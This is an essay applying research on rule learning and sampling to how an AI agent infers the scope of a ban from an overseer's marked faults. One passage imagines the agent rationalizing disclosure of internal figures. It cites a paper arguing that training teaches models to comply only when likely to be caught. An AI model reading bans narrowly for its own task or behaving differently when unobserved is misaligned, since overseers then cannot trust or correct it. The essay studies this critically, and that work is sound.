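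When an overseer reviews everything but reports only faults, as in the plaxium test, and all her marks fall on emails, the absence of marks elsewhere suggests that the rule applies only to emails. When she reads only the email log, like the expedition that collected only small birds, every fault she reports will be in an email, whatever the rule is.

Suppose that, besides sending the ten routine emails, the agent had posted internal figures other than the budget in channels shared with clients before a meeting. Suppose also that it had done this three times, and that these posts were not marked as wrong either. Only the purpose ban forbids them.

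| Overseer | Exact-act | Tool | Argument | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the email log, catches 80% of violations there | 11.1% | 0% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Reviews everything, catches 80% | 24.8% | 0% | 74.3% | 1.0% |
| Reviews everything, catches 10% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 37.5% | 45.6% |

The overseer who reads only the email log catches 80 percent of faults in emails and none in posts. Her silence is therefore strong evidence against the tool ban but doesn't count against the purpose ban. An agent that assumed she reviewed everything would almost entirely abandon the purpose ban and go on showing clients internal figures in the shared channels. The problem is sharper with automated tests. A test that scans every outgoing attachment may catch all the violations it looks for, but the agent can't conclude anything about the wiki from its results.

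The effect of the filter also depends on how much evidence people have. In a second experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 225 people used a robot to collect rocks on a distant planet. For some, the robot's claw could hold only small rocks; for others, its camera picked out only rocks containing plaxium. After two small rocks with plaxium, the groups did not clearly differ in how willing they were to believe that large rocks contained it too. After six and after twelve, the camera group was much less willing to believe this. This is sensible, since two small rocks in a row could easily be chance.

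Absence should also count for less if the missing cases were rare to begin with. The researchers told 789 people that large rocks were either rare or common, by a ratio of about six to one, but this did not clearly change the effect of the filter. Rarity did change the effect in a fourth experiment, which used a ratio of 25 to one and an extra screen of pictures to emphasize it. So people can take rarity into account, but they easily overlook it.

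An agent has less excuse for misreading a lack of marks, because its log records how often it did each kind of thing. If it has never posted figures in a shared channel, the lack of marks on such posts is no evidence of whether they are acceptable, even if the overseer reviews everything.

An agent learns most from explicit approval when it covers steps the overseer hadn't been checking. In the island experiment, some participants later saw five other animals without plaxium blood. This clearly narrowed the conclusions of people whose expedition had collected only small birds, but had no clear effect on people whose expedition had used the plaxium test, who had in effect already counted the absence of other animals as evidence. Likewise, an agent learns something new from "posts in the shared channel are fine" if the overseer reads only email, but very little if the overseer has been reviewing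 the posts all along.

### A fault chosen as a lesson

Sometimes the overseer does choose which fault to mark, and chooses it to teach the agent something. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this with two equations, one for the teacher and one for the learner:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

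The teacher has a rule h in mind and picks an example d. She favors examples that would lead the learner to the right rule. The learner knows this and asks which rule would have made her pick d. α measures how strongly she favors the best examples. When α is 0, she picks at random among the examples that fit the rule. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. Each equation depends on the other, so they start with a teacher who picks at random and repeat the two calculations until the results stop changing.

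In the budget email case, suppose the overseer can mark one of four logged actions: the budget email itself, an agenda email, a wiki summary of the budget, or a post of other internal figures in the shared channel. If she wants to teach the tool ban, the agenda email is by far the best example, because only the tool ban forbids it. For the same reason, the wiki summary is the best example for the argument ban, and the post is the best for the purpose ban. One round of the calculation, starting from a learner who assumes weak sampling, gives the following results.

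| Ban the overseer wants to teach | Chance she picks the budget email | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-act | 100% | 10% | 29% |
| Tool | 9% | 10% | 3% |
| Argument | 23% | 30% | 20% |
| Purpose | 33% | 50% | 48% |

The probability of the exact-act ban nearly triples, because an overseer with a wider rule in mind could have conveyed it more clearly by marking a different action. This change depends on which other actions she could have marked. If the budget email was the only one of the four actions in the log, she couldn't have marked anything else, and the probabilities go back to the priors.

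Helpful teachers pick cases near the boundary of a rule. Shafto and colleagues tested this with 73 students in a "rectangle game", where a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle to show a learner where it is. Students in the teacher's role put most of the inside points in the corners. After adjusting for area, 97 percent of the outside points fell in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

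Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with edges close to the points outside them. Another group picked two points themselves and then found out whether these were inside. They had no reason to assume that their points lay near an edge, and they didn't. Similarly, an agent whose overseer marks whatever it happens to do has no reason to assume that a step marked as wrong lies near the boundary between right and wrong.

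A fault the overseer chose deliberately can therefore imply a wider ban. Suppose the agent has shown clients a full budget, a summary of costs and a single rounded total, and the overseer reviews the log and marks only the rounded total. If she chose it as a lesson, it is probably the mildest disclosure she objects to, and the budget and the summary are forbidden too. If she marked it because it was the first one she came across, the agent can infer little from its mildness about where her rule begins.

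People can generalize differently from identical examples depending on how they believe the examples were chosen. In another experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 84 people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. They generalized less widely when told that a teacher had picked the lines than when told that the lines were a random sample, regardless of which was true.

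### How an example of something allowed can widen a ban

*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) found that telling an agent something is allowed can widen a ban. In the paper, "negative" evidence is a case that lacks the property in question. If the property is being forbidden, a negative example is an action known to be acceptable, not a marked fault.

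In the first experiment, with 175 students, one item stated that Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain and asked how likely it was that Nirvana's music did too. The average answer across this and similar topics was 35 percent. It rose to 54 percent when the students also learned that something less similar lacked the property (for example, that the sound of a falling rock does not produce alpha waves). A second experiment, with 79 students and animal categories, found a somewhat smaller effect. People who heard that dogs have a property were more willing to extend it to donkeys when they also heard that magpies lack it.

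The falling rock rules out the hypothesis that all sounds have the property. By itself, this doesn't make it more likely that Nirvana's music has it. But if a helpful person picked the example, she could have mentioned Metallica if she meant only classical music, so her choice of a rock suggests that the property extends to music in general. Voorspoels and colleagues worked this out for an imagined domain of 100 sounds.

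| How far the property extends | Sounds covered | After Mozart | Rock picked at random from all sounds | Rock picked at random from sounds without the property | Rock picked to be helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's music only | 5 | 13% | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| Classical music | 10 | 38% | 43% | 32% | 24% |
| All music | 50 | 38% | 43% | 58% | 70% |
| All sounds | 100 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

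Only the third experiment varied what people believed about how the negative example was chosen. Of its 200 participants, some heard that people in an earlier experiment had judged the example helpful. Others turned over a card from a face-down deck of 49 and saw the same example whichever card they picked. The negative example widened generalization for those who thought someone had chosen it to help. For those who thought it was random, the data favored no effect by about 7 to 1. Students in the first two experiments were not told where the facts came from, and Voorspoels and colleagues think these students assumed the experimenter was being helpful.

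Young children also respond to whether examples were chosen deliberately. In *Accentuate the negative*, a study of 98 children aged three to five, children generalized more from samples that included negative evidence than from samples of positive evidence, but only when the experimenter described the selection as deliberate. The older children generalized more from deliberate samples than the younger ones did.

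Suppose the overseer marks the budget email as wrong and adds, "Sending clients the agenda is fine." If she chose the agenda to show where the ban stops, the agent should suspect that most things between the budget and the agenda are forbidden, because she could have said that the final version was fine if she had wanted to forbid only this draft. If she mentioned the agenda just because it was the next item in the log, the agent should rule out only a ban on the email tool itself.

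The experiments used nested categories, such as classical music within music within sound, but bans often overlap without nesting. With overlapping bans, an approved example can make the agent more cautious elsewhere, even if nobody chose the example to be helpful. Hearing that an agenda email is fine rules out the tool ban, which raises the probability of the argument ban from 30 to 33 percent and that of the purpose ban from 50 to 56 percent. The agent then becomes slightly more wary of the wiki summary, because the tool ban was one of the readings under which the summary was acceptable.

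### When the agent doesn't know why the overseer marked this step

An agent often can't tell whether a mark was meant as a lesson, so it has to assume one or the other. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two possible mistakes for a robot that learns a person's objective from her behavior. A "literal" human just pursues the objective, while a "pedagogic" human acts to teach it to a robot that takes her behavior literally. The paper proves that when the human and robot share the same payoff, a robot that mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one always does worse than a robot that mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal one.

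A literal reading still works for the pedagogic human because she planned her behavior for a literal robot, whereas a robot that looks for lessons in ordinary behavior sees hints the human didn't intend. The proof is about people demonstrating an objective, not people marking an agent's steps, so it supports the same policy for marked faults only by analogy.

If the analogy holds, an agent that doesn't know its overseer's intentions should start by assuming weak sampling. Each possible ban that covers the marked step keeps its prior probability, and the agent then adjusts for the steps it took that weren't marked. It should assume the overseer chose the step to teach a rule only if there is some sign of that, such as the overseer writing "for example", pairing the fault with something allowed, or skipping several similar steps to mark an older one.

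The catch rate will usually be uncertain too. Suppose that, having seen the mark on the budget email, the agent thinks catch rates of 10 and 80 percent are equally likely. It should work out the chance of ten misses under each rate and average the two results, which leaves the probability of the tool ban at 1.9 percent after the ten unmarked emails. If it instead averaged the catch rates and applied the resulting 45 percent to those emails, the probability would fall to 0.03 percent, about 70 times lower.

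The most important possibility is that nobody reads the email log, and the overseer learned of the budget email only because the client replied to it. If the agent gives this a 30 percent chance, the probability of a tool ban can never fall below 3.2 percent, however many emails go unmarked.

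## How far do people extend a prohibition from a few violations?

The experiments closest to the agent's problem are about rules rather than words or numbers. People see a few violations of an unstated rule and then judge whether new cases also break it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his collaborators ran most of these experiments to find out how children pick up moral rules from so little evidence.

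### Causing an outcome and allowing it

Many rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it. For example, breaking a promise is wrong, but letting a stranger break one usually isn't. Psychologists call these rules act-based. Consequence-based rules also forbid allowing the outcome.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, asked how people come to read a rule in the narrower, act-based way. A blog post on the paper, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes the experiments. Participants saw examples of a person doing something that brought about an outcome, and then judged test cases. They counted other actions with other outcomes of a similar kind as violations, but didn't count failing to prevent the outcome unless the examples had included such failures. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that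 one example was enough to produce this pattern.

So people generalized easily from one action to another, but not to omissions. An agent that generalized the same way from the budget email would ignore internal figures that a colleague had already saved in a folder the client can open. An act-based purpose ban allows this, since it only forbids the agent from adding figures to the folder. If the ban is consequence-based, the agent has to close the folder to the client or tell someone about it. None of the 256 candidate bans captures this difference, because they all describe things the agent does.

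### Why one example might be enough

Nichols and colleagues use the size principle to explain the narrow reading. The cases in which someone causes an outcome are a subset of those in which someone causes or allows it. If the rule covered both, it would be a coincidence that every known violation involved causing the outcome.

One violation isn't much of a coincidence, though. If the rule against allowing covered 2.5 times as many cases as the rule against causing, a single violation would raise the probability of the narrower rule only from 50 to 71 percent. The size principle can therefore produce a confident act-based reading from one example only if the rule against allowing covers far more cases. Perhaps it does, since at any moment a person is failing to prevent many things, but then the strength of the inference depends on how one counts omissions.

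The size principle also assumes that the violations are random draws from what the rule forbids, as *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) states openly. Children rarely see such draws. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of parent-child conversations in which explicit moral instruction was rare and mostly took the form of "no!" or "don't!". A parent who shouts "don't!" is labeling what the child has just done, much as the overseer labeled the budget email. This is weak sampling, so the size principle doesn't apply and a narrow reading has to come from the prior. In the laboratory, the experimenter picked the violations, so participants could reasonably treat them as samples of what the rule forbids.

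Ayars and Nichols investigated where such a prior comes from. People might be born expecting rules to be act-based. Ayars and Nichols propose instead that people form an overhypothesis, a learned expectation about what kind of rule a new one will be, because most of the rules they learn are act-based. They tested this proposal in three studies.

- In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, followed by a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule forbade allowing the outcome.
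- The second study compared people who had learned one consequence-based rule with people who had learned three. The second group was more likely to read the new rule as consequence-based.
- In the third, participants read examples of laws that were either act-based or punished accidents too, which lawyers call strict liability. Those who had read about strict liability were more likely to think that an unrelated new rule covered accidents.

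The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier rules made a difference without changing how many cases each reading of the new rule covers. Expectations about kinds of rules also matter, and a handful of examples can shift them. The studies are less decisive about where the usual expectation comes from, since experience could also shift an innate bias. Participants may also have learned only what this experimenter's rules were like. That would be the more useful lesson for an agent, because it needs to know what its particular overseer tends to object to.

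The size principle and the overhypothesis are compatible. The first concerns the likelihood and the second the prior.

### Is this really how people learn rules?

In *Rational rules*, Nichols generalizes these findings into a theory that people learn the main features of moral rules by statistical inference. He developed it as an alternative to nativism, the view that children must be born with some of this structure because they make finer moral distinctions than their evidence could teach them.

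A nativist can object that Nichols's theory assumes the learner already has concepts such as cause, intention and permission, along with a short list of candidate rules, and uses statistics only to choose among them. Nichols can reply that he wasn't trying to explain where the concepts come from. If ordinary evidence is enough to choose among these rules, the sophistication of children's rules is no longer a reason to think the choice is innate. I think this reply works, but it only shows that children could learn this way. The same objection applies to an agent, whose 256 candidate bans exist because somebody wrote down the ladders.

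May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, is sympathetic to the theory but has several complaints. One is that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and unanswered emails, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Nichols has an answer, since participants widened the rule once they saw omissions among the violations.

May also points out that the learner's evidence is mainly what parents or society call a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. *Learning social rules* makes the related objection that moral rules, unlike arbitrary ones, should depend on reflection about their purposes. These objections matter less for an agent that only wants to know what its overseer forbids, because the overseer's verdicts are good evidence of that.

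May's last complaint, that people also revise rules by noticing inconsistencies, is harder to answer. He suggests that many Americans changed their minds about homosexuality when they noticed that they loved and respected a gay relative but rejected relationships like that relative's. An agent can face a similar inconsistency if the overseer marks the budget email as wrong but sends clients cost summaries herself. The agent can't resolve that conflict by counting marked faults.

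### One group or everyone

Rules also differ in whom they apply to. Partington and colleagues call a rule parochial if it applies to only one group and inclusive if it applies to everyone. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore ribbons. A video labeled four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, "This is against the rule."

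Participants then judged whether other ribbon wearers were breaking the rule, including one from the group with the violations, one from the other group and a visitor of a third kind. They then repeated the whole procedure with hats. The share of the island's population that belonged to the group with the violations varied between participants. If the rule applied to everyone and the violations were random, all four violations would come from a 20 percent minority only about once in 600 tries, but from an 80 percent majority 41 percent of the time.

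The table gives the percentage of judgments that the new individual was breaking the rule. The last column gives the predictions of a Bayesian model that uses the size principle and assigns equal priors to parochial and inclusive rules.

| Share of the island in the group with violations | Same group | Other group | Visitor | Model's prediction for the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 28 | 42 | 0.1 |
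| 50% | 87 | 39 | 48 | 6 |
| 80% | 92 | 48 | 53 | 29 |
| 100% | 83 | 71 | 72 | 50 |

Adults took group size into account, as the size principle predicts, but they extended the rule to outsiders much more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues call this an inclusive bias and suggest that it may come from an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. They also mention that people may give the inclusive rule an extra boost after seeing that it fits the evidence.

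But a fixed prior in favor of inclusive rules can't account for all the numbers. The model would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 for an inclusive rule to reach 28 percent in the first row, but 10 to 1 in the second and only a little more than 2 to 1 in the third. In their 2020 report on the same adults, Partington and colleagues tried prior odds from 2 to 1 up to 200 to 1 and concluded that moderate odds fit the middle conditions. The rows suggest that people respond to group size, but much less than the formula predicts. They may not have treated four violations in one video as four independent draws. Or some participants may have used the group sizes while others ignored them, which would have a similar effect on the averages.

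In the 20 percent condition, participants applied the rule more often to the visitor (42 percent) than to the other group (28 percent). They had seen members of the other group wearing ribbons without any label, while the visitor had only just arrived. They may have treated the missing labels as evidence that the rule didn't apply to the other group, as an agent should when its overseer reviews everything.

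Partington and colleagues repeated the 20 and 80 percent conditions with 120 children aged five to eight. When the violations came from a 20 percent minority, the five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 66 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the seven- and eight-year-olds. The younger children's yes-or-no judgments were not sensitive to group size. But when the children stated the rule in their own words, 45 percent of the answers in the 20 percent condition described a parochial rule, compared with 31 percent in the 80 percent condition.

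People therefore seem to lean toward narrow rules about whether allowing an outcome counts as a violation, but toward broad rules about who must follow them. No single setting for how broadly to generalize would reproduce both results, so an agent that copied people would need a separate expectation for each part of an action's description.

### Actions that no rule mentions

Once people have settled what a rule covers, they still have to decide whether everything else is allowed. There are two simple closure principles for this: natural liberty, which allows anything that no rule forbids, and residual prohibition, which forbids anything that no rule permits.

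Nichols and the philosopher Gerald Gaus found in 2018 that people choose between these principles according to the kind of rules they have learned. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, describe the design and repeat it with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where the mice have a book of only two rules. Half the participants read rules that allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, while the other half read rules that forbade both visits. Everyone then rated a visit to the green barn on scales from 1 to 6.

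| Rules in the book | How permissible is the green barn? | How forbidden is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 |

The participants seem to have expected whoever taught the rules to mention the cases that matter. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017), which reports an earlier series of experiments, quotes people who explained that a ban on the green barn would have been in the rules. The evidence for residual prohibition was weaker in that series. In two experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, those who had learned prohibitions favored natural liberty, but the answers of those who had learned permissions didn't differ significantly from chance.

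In another experiment, with 93 participants, some people learned one permission rule and one prohibition rule. Their answers differed greatly from the permission group's but only slightly from the prohibition group's, so natural liberty seems to be the default when the evidence is mixed. But Nichols and Gaus found in 2018 that people were less inclined to assume natural liberty when the unmentioned action could do harm.

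Gaus and Nichols think natural liberty is also the better principle for an open society, because it lets people explore circumstances that no rule-maker foresaw. That argument applies to an agent only if somebody will notice when its explorations go wrong.

An agent's instructions often list things it must do, such as booking a room and collecting figures. Stegall and colleagues gave 40 adults two such rules ("Mice must visit the Red Barn"). The adults then rated the green barn, which neither rule mentioned. Their rating for permissible was 4.02, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5, and their rating for forbidden was 2.68, significantly below it. Children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion from such rules. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a list of tasks as a list of permissions, because it is a poor guide to whether other actions are allowed.

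The wording of the barn rules also settles their scope: a rule about the red barn doesn't mention the green one. A marked fault has no wording. Before the agent can apply a closure principle, it has to estimate which actions the unknown ban covers. If p is the total probability of the bans that cover an action, and q is the chance that an action outside all of those bans is forbidden anyway, then

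P(forbidden) = p + (1 − p) × q

Natural liberty sets q to 0, and residual prohibition sets it to 1. The calculations for the budget email have so far used a q of 0, which gives strange answers in some cases. For example, the agent might consider posting internal figures from outside the budget in a channel shared with a journalist. The post doesn't use email or the draft, or show the client anything, so none of the four bans covers it and p is 0. Under natural liberty, the agent would conclude that the post is certainly acceptable.

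If people's caution about harm is sensible, q should depend on the action. The agent might set q to 60 percent for the journalist and 2 percent for emailing the client an agenda. The chance that the post is forbidden then rises from 0 to 60 percent. Under weak sampling, the chance that the agenda email is forbidden rises only from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

### Where the priors come from

These experiments can't establish an agent's priors or show how it will respond when one of its own steps is marked wrong in the middle of a job. The participants had a lifetime of experience with human rules, while a language model may have learned quite different expectations from its training. The participants also knew that there was a rule to find, judged what others did, and had little to lose by getting it wrong. But an agent can still apply the idea of an overhypothesis by learning from earlier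 corrections what kind of correction to expect.

Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum worked out a mathematical version of this idea in 2007. They started from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who introduced the term "overhypothesis" in 1955. Someone draws marbles from several bags and finds that each bag contains only one color, although the color differs from bag to bag. A single blue marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the whole bag is blue. If the earlier bags had all been mixed, one blue marble would be much weaker evidence.

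In their model, each bag i has its own proportions of colors, θ_i, and the observed marbles y_i are draws from those proportions:

θ_i ~ Dirichlet(αβ)

y_i ~ Multinomial(θ_i)

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to assign probabilities to sets of proportions. Here β is the average mix of colors across bags, and α controls how closely each bag follows that average. Most bags are nearly all one color when α is small, while every bag resembles the average when α is large. The learner estimates α and β from the bags it has seen, and these estimates are its overhypothesis.

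For the agent, each overseer is a bag and each of her corrections is a marble. The color is the level of the correction: exact act, tool, argument or purpose. If an overseer has made N corrections, n_k of them at level k, the probability that her next correction is at level k is

P(level k) = (αβ_k + n_k) / (α + N)

The terms αβ_k act as starting counts. The running example starts with a count of one for each level, so α is 4 and each β_k is 1/4. The overseer has already made and explained six corrections, two about arguments and four about purposes.

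| Level | Starting count | Earlier corrections | Total | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact act | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Tool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Argument | 1 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Purpose | 1 | 4 | 5 | 50% |

The agent had these priors before the overseer marked the budget email. They depend on α as well as on the six corrections. In the next table, α changes and β stays the same. The last column is for a different overseer, who has made just one earlier correction, about a purpose.

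| α | Exact act | Tool | Argument | Purpose | Purpose, after one earlier correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 2% | 33% | 64% | 79% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 40 | 22% | 22% | 26% | 30% | 27% |

With an α of 0.4, the agent expects each overseer to object mostly at one level, so it learns a lot from a single explained correction. The purpose ban would then stay ahead even under strong sampling, which earlier gave the odd result that one fault favored the exact-act ban. The exact-act ban gains a factor of 8 from its smaller size, but its prior would be 41 times lower than the purpose ban's.

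The agent can't determine α from this overseer alone, because her six corrections are almost equally likely whether α is 0.4 or 4. Records from other overseers would help. Each additional overseer whose six corrections all fall at the same level multiplies the odds that α is 0.4 rather than 4 by about 12.

This all depends on the overseer having explained her earlier corrections. The agent doesn't know the level of the budget email, so it can't add that email to the counts. If it counted its best guess anyway, the prior for purpose bans would rise from 50 to 55 percent. After ten unexplained faults counted this way, the prior would reach 75 percent, even though the overseer had given no further evidence that she cared about purposes.

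## When should a ban follow the reason behind it?

The overseer's six earlier corrections helped the agent because she had explained them. If the agent knew why she objected to the budget email, it would learn both the level of her objection and which details of the email mattered. It could then draw a fairly exact ban from a single fault.

### Keeping only what the explanation needs

Computer scientists worked out a method for this in the 1980s. Most learning programs of the time looked for what many examples had in common. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described programs that learn from one example instead. Such a program uses stored knowledge to prove that the example belongs to a concept, then keeps only the features used in the proof.

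In one illustration, the program has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another, and its example is a red box on a blue end table. It knows that stacking is safe if the upper object is lighter than the lower one. It multiplies the box's volume (1) by its density (0.1) to get a weight of 0.1, and it assumes that end tables weigh 5, which proves that the stack is safe. The objects' colors and owners play no part in the proof, so the program drops them. Finally, it replaces the box's measurements with the condition they had to meet:

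x is safe to stack on y if volume(x) × density(x) < 5 and y is an end table

Besides the example and a definition of the concept, the program needs a domain theory, a set of rules and facts about the subject. It also needs what Mitchell and colleagues call an operationality criterion, a requirement that the result use terms the program can easily check. An agent also needs terms it can easily check, such as whether a file lists costs next to prices, because it can't tell just by looking at the file whether sending it "is wrong".

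Suppose the agent knows four things that bear on the budget email:

- Emailing material to people gives them access to it.
- People with access to material that shows the company's margins (what it earns above its costs) learn the margins.
- If people who are about to negotiate a price with the company learn its margins, its bargaining position weakens.
- Weakening the company's bargaining position is wrong.

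The agent can now work back from "wrong" to the email and see what each detail contributed.

| Detail of the email | Its part in the explanation | What the ban keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The email tool | gave the client access | any way of giving access |
| The draft budget | showed the margins | any material that shows the margins |
| This contact at the client | will negotiate the price | anyone negotiating for the other side |
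| Sent before the meeting | the price was still open | the period until the two sides agree on a price |
| File name, file size, subject line | none | nothing |

Removing the specific tool from a ban takes an extra step. In *Explanation-Based Learning*, DeJong and Mooney (1986) objected that the method of Mitchell and colleagues keeps too many details. In their example, a program learns about kidnapping from a story in which the kidnapper telephones the victim's father. The call is part of the proof because it is how the father learns the terms, so the program would conclude that every kidnapping involves a telephone. DeJong and Mooney propose replacing such a step with a more general one that the program already knows and that does the same job, in this case communicating. The same method would replace "emailing" with "giving access" in a ban.

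Like the purpose ban, the resulting ban allows the agenda email and the wiki summary but rules out posting the margins in the shared channel. The purpose ban is broader because it covers all internal figures, including ones that would not reveal anything about margins to the client, such as visits to the company's website. "Material that shows the margins" was not on the argument ladder, so an explanation can supply a rung that the ladder is missing.

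The explanation can also extend the ban to cases that none of the four readings covered, such as posting figures in a channel shared with a journalist. It covers that case provided the figures show the margins and the agent knows that journalists publish what they are sent and that clients read the news. It helps less with the folder that a colleague left open to the client, because the agent can work out that the open folder is harmful, but not whether closing it is the agent's job.

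### A valid proof of the wrong ban

A system called RIMRULE has since applied the method to language-model agents. The method depends entirely on what the learner already believes. Suppose the agent knows that the client's mail server rejects files over 10 megabytes and that the draft was 14 megabytes. It can prove that the email was a mistake, because the client would never have received the draft and would have arrived unprepared. The proof depends on the tool and the file size but not on the file's contents, so the agent bans itself from emailing large files to this client and uploads the draft to the shared channel.

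This is worse than having no explanation. An agent that was unsure why the overseer objected might have hesitated before uploading, but this one has a reason to think uploading is the right way to do the job.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a good domain theory, which is unrealistic for most real tasks. They list three ways a theory can fall short. It may be incomplete. An agent that hasn't been told about the negotiation, for example, cannot construct the right explanation and may settle for a wrong one. The theory may also be intractable, as in chess, where the rules explain in principle why any move is good or bad, but nobody can work out all their consequences. Or it may be inconsistent, so that the learner can prove contradictory conclusions. In the stacking example, the program could derive two weights for the same table, one from its volume and density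 and the other from the default.

An agent that can construct several explanations should treat them like the competing bans and keep a probability for each. Suppose it gives the margins 70 percent and the file size 30. It then remembers emailing this client a 20-megabyte brochure, which the overseer didn't mark. If she catches 80 percent of violations, the file-size explanation falls to 8 percent:

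(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 0.08

The chance that the overseer would object to the upload rises from 70 percent to 92 percent. The brochure contained no internal figures, so the margins explanation gave no reason to expect her to mark it.

Later failures can also help an agent correct its explanation. DeJong and Mooney describe a program that has learned that a cup must have a handle for lifting, so it accepts a cup with a handle over the top, like a pail's, which nobody can drink from because the hand is in the way. The program can then search its proof for the faulty assumption, which is that any handle good for lifting will do. DeJong and Mooney knew of no system at the time that made such repairs. If the overseer also marks the agent's upload as wrong, the agent could make the same kind of repair, since the channel has no size limit and file size therefore can't explain the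 second mark.

They also point out that hints steer a learner toward some explanations and away from others. Someone told to "try tungsten" is more likely to invent the ordinary light bulb and less likely to invent the neon light. If the overseer had written only "the attachment!", she might have pushed the agent toward the file-size explanation without meaning to.

### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers disagree about whether to apply a rule by its wording or by its purpose. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) traces the debate to a 1958 exchange between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of settled meaning. People can argue about bicycles and roller skates, but they can see without moral reasoning that the rule covers ordinary cars. Fuller asked about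 patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle but endangers nobody, and Fuller concluded that even the easy cases depend on what the rule is for.

Frederick Schauer, a later legal philosopher, named the two ways a rule's wording can fail to match its purpose. A ban on wearing shoes in the house, meant to keep the floor clean, is over-inclusive (too broad for its purpose) when it stops someone from trying on a brand-new pair. It is under-inclusive (too narrow) when it lets in a barefoot guest with muddy feet.

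Marking a step as wrong doesn't state a rule, so the agent has to word one itself when it saves the lesson for later. Suppose it emailed a draft budget to a client, the step was marked wrong, and it saved the rule "never email budgets to clients". It will eventually withhold a final budget that the client has to sign, and the rule won't stop it from reading a draft aloud on a call.

The case for purpose bans is that they avoid both mistakes. A purpose ban covers methods that nobody had in mind when the overseer marked the email, including tools that the company installs next year. It also allows harmless uses of the same tools. Of the 100 actions in the earlier example, 40 used email and only 8 let a client see internal figures before a meeting. If only those 8 are forbidden, a tool ban blocks at least 32 acceptable emails and may still miss up to 7 disclosures. The agent can also infer from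 the reason when the ban ends, because once the two sides have settled the price, there is no bargaining position left to protect.

Schauer nevertheless defends sticking to the wording, even when it gives the wrong answer in a particular case. Judges who do so decide faster and with less effort. They may also make fewer mistakes overall, because people often go wrong when they try to work out the best result in every case. Clear wording also makes behavior more predictable. An overseer can check in seconds whether the agent emailed a budget, but she may need an afternoon to decide whether it weakened the company's position. And two agents that prepare the same meeting, each judging by the ban's purpose, may disagree about what it covers.

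### The purpose is another guess

Even an agent that has found the right explanation can state the purpose at several levels. The purpose might be to keep this client from learning the margins, to protect the company's position in price talks, or to protect its profits. Telling the client that a rival supplier has dropped out would help the company in the talks and harm none of these purposes. Telling the client that the company urgently needs the contract would reveal no margins but would weaken the company's position. Booking an expensive meeting room would affect only profits. The agent can't determine the right level from the explanation because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, how far a program generalizes depends strongly on how generally the rules in its domain theory are worded. The agent therefore faces the problem of the ladders again when it states the purpose.

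A purpose ban also takes judgment each time the agent applies it. DeJong and Mooney made a related criticism of the operationality criterion, that how easy a test is depends on the case. In their examples, a program can instantly check whether "2 + 2 = 4" is provable, but nobody at the time had proved Fermat's last theorem. Similarly, "Does this show our margins?" is easy to answer for a spreadsheet with a column headed "margin". It is much harder to answer for a slide about staffing levels, because a client that knows the industry's wages could use the slide to work out the costs. Two documents that are harmless separately may also reveal the margins together.

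The agent isn't a neutral judge of these questions either. Its task is to prepare a successful meeting, and sharing figures may help, so it has a reason to read the ban narrowly. It could tell itself that a certain slide will do no harm because the client can't work out the margins from it, or that the harm is worthwhile because showing the slide will close the deal.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a genuine norm rules out the second kind of excuse completely. Under a norm against disclosure, the closed deal does not count as a justification for disclosing at all. The paper objects that current training instead turns norms into penalties, which a large enough gain can outweigh. It adds that training penalizes only the violations that someone notices, so a model does better by complying only when it is likely to be caught.

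If that is right, a purpose ban should let the agent consider whether an action would reveal the margins, but not whether revealing them would be worth it. The agent could still use the first excuse. It could partly guard against this by using its guess about the ban's purpose to extend the ban to other actions, but never to excuse repeating the marked one. The overseer would then have to permit any repeat herself.

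### Do people go by the text or the purpose?

Struchiner and colleagues treated the disagreement between Hart and Fuller as a question about how people actually reason. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one annoyed the customers. They judged whether various visitors had broken the rule, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each animal or object was a dog and whether it bothered other customers.

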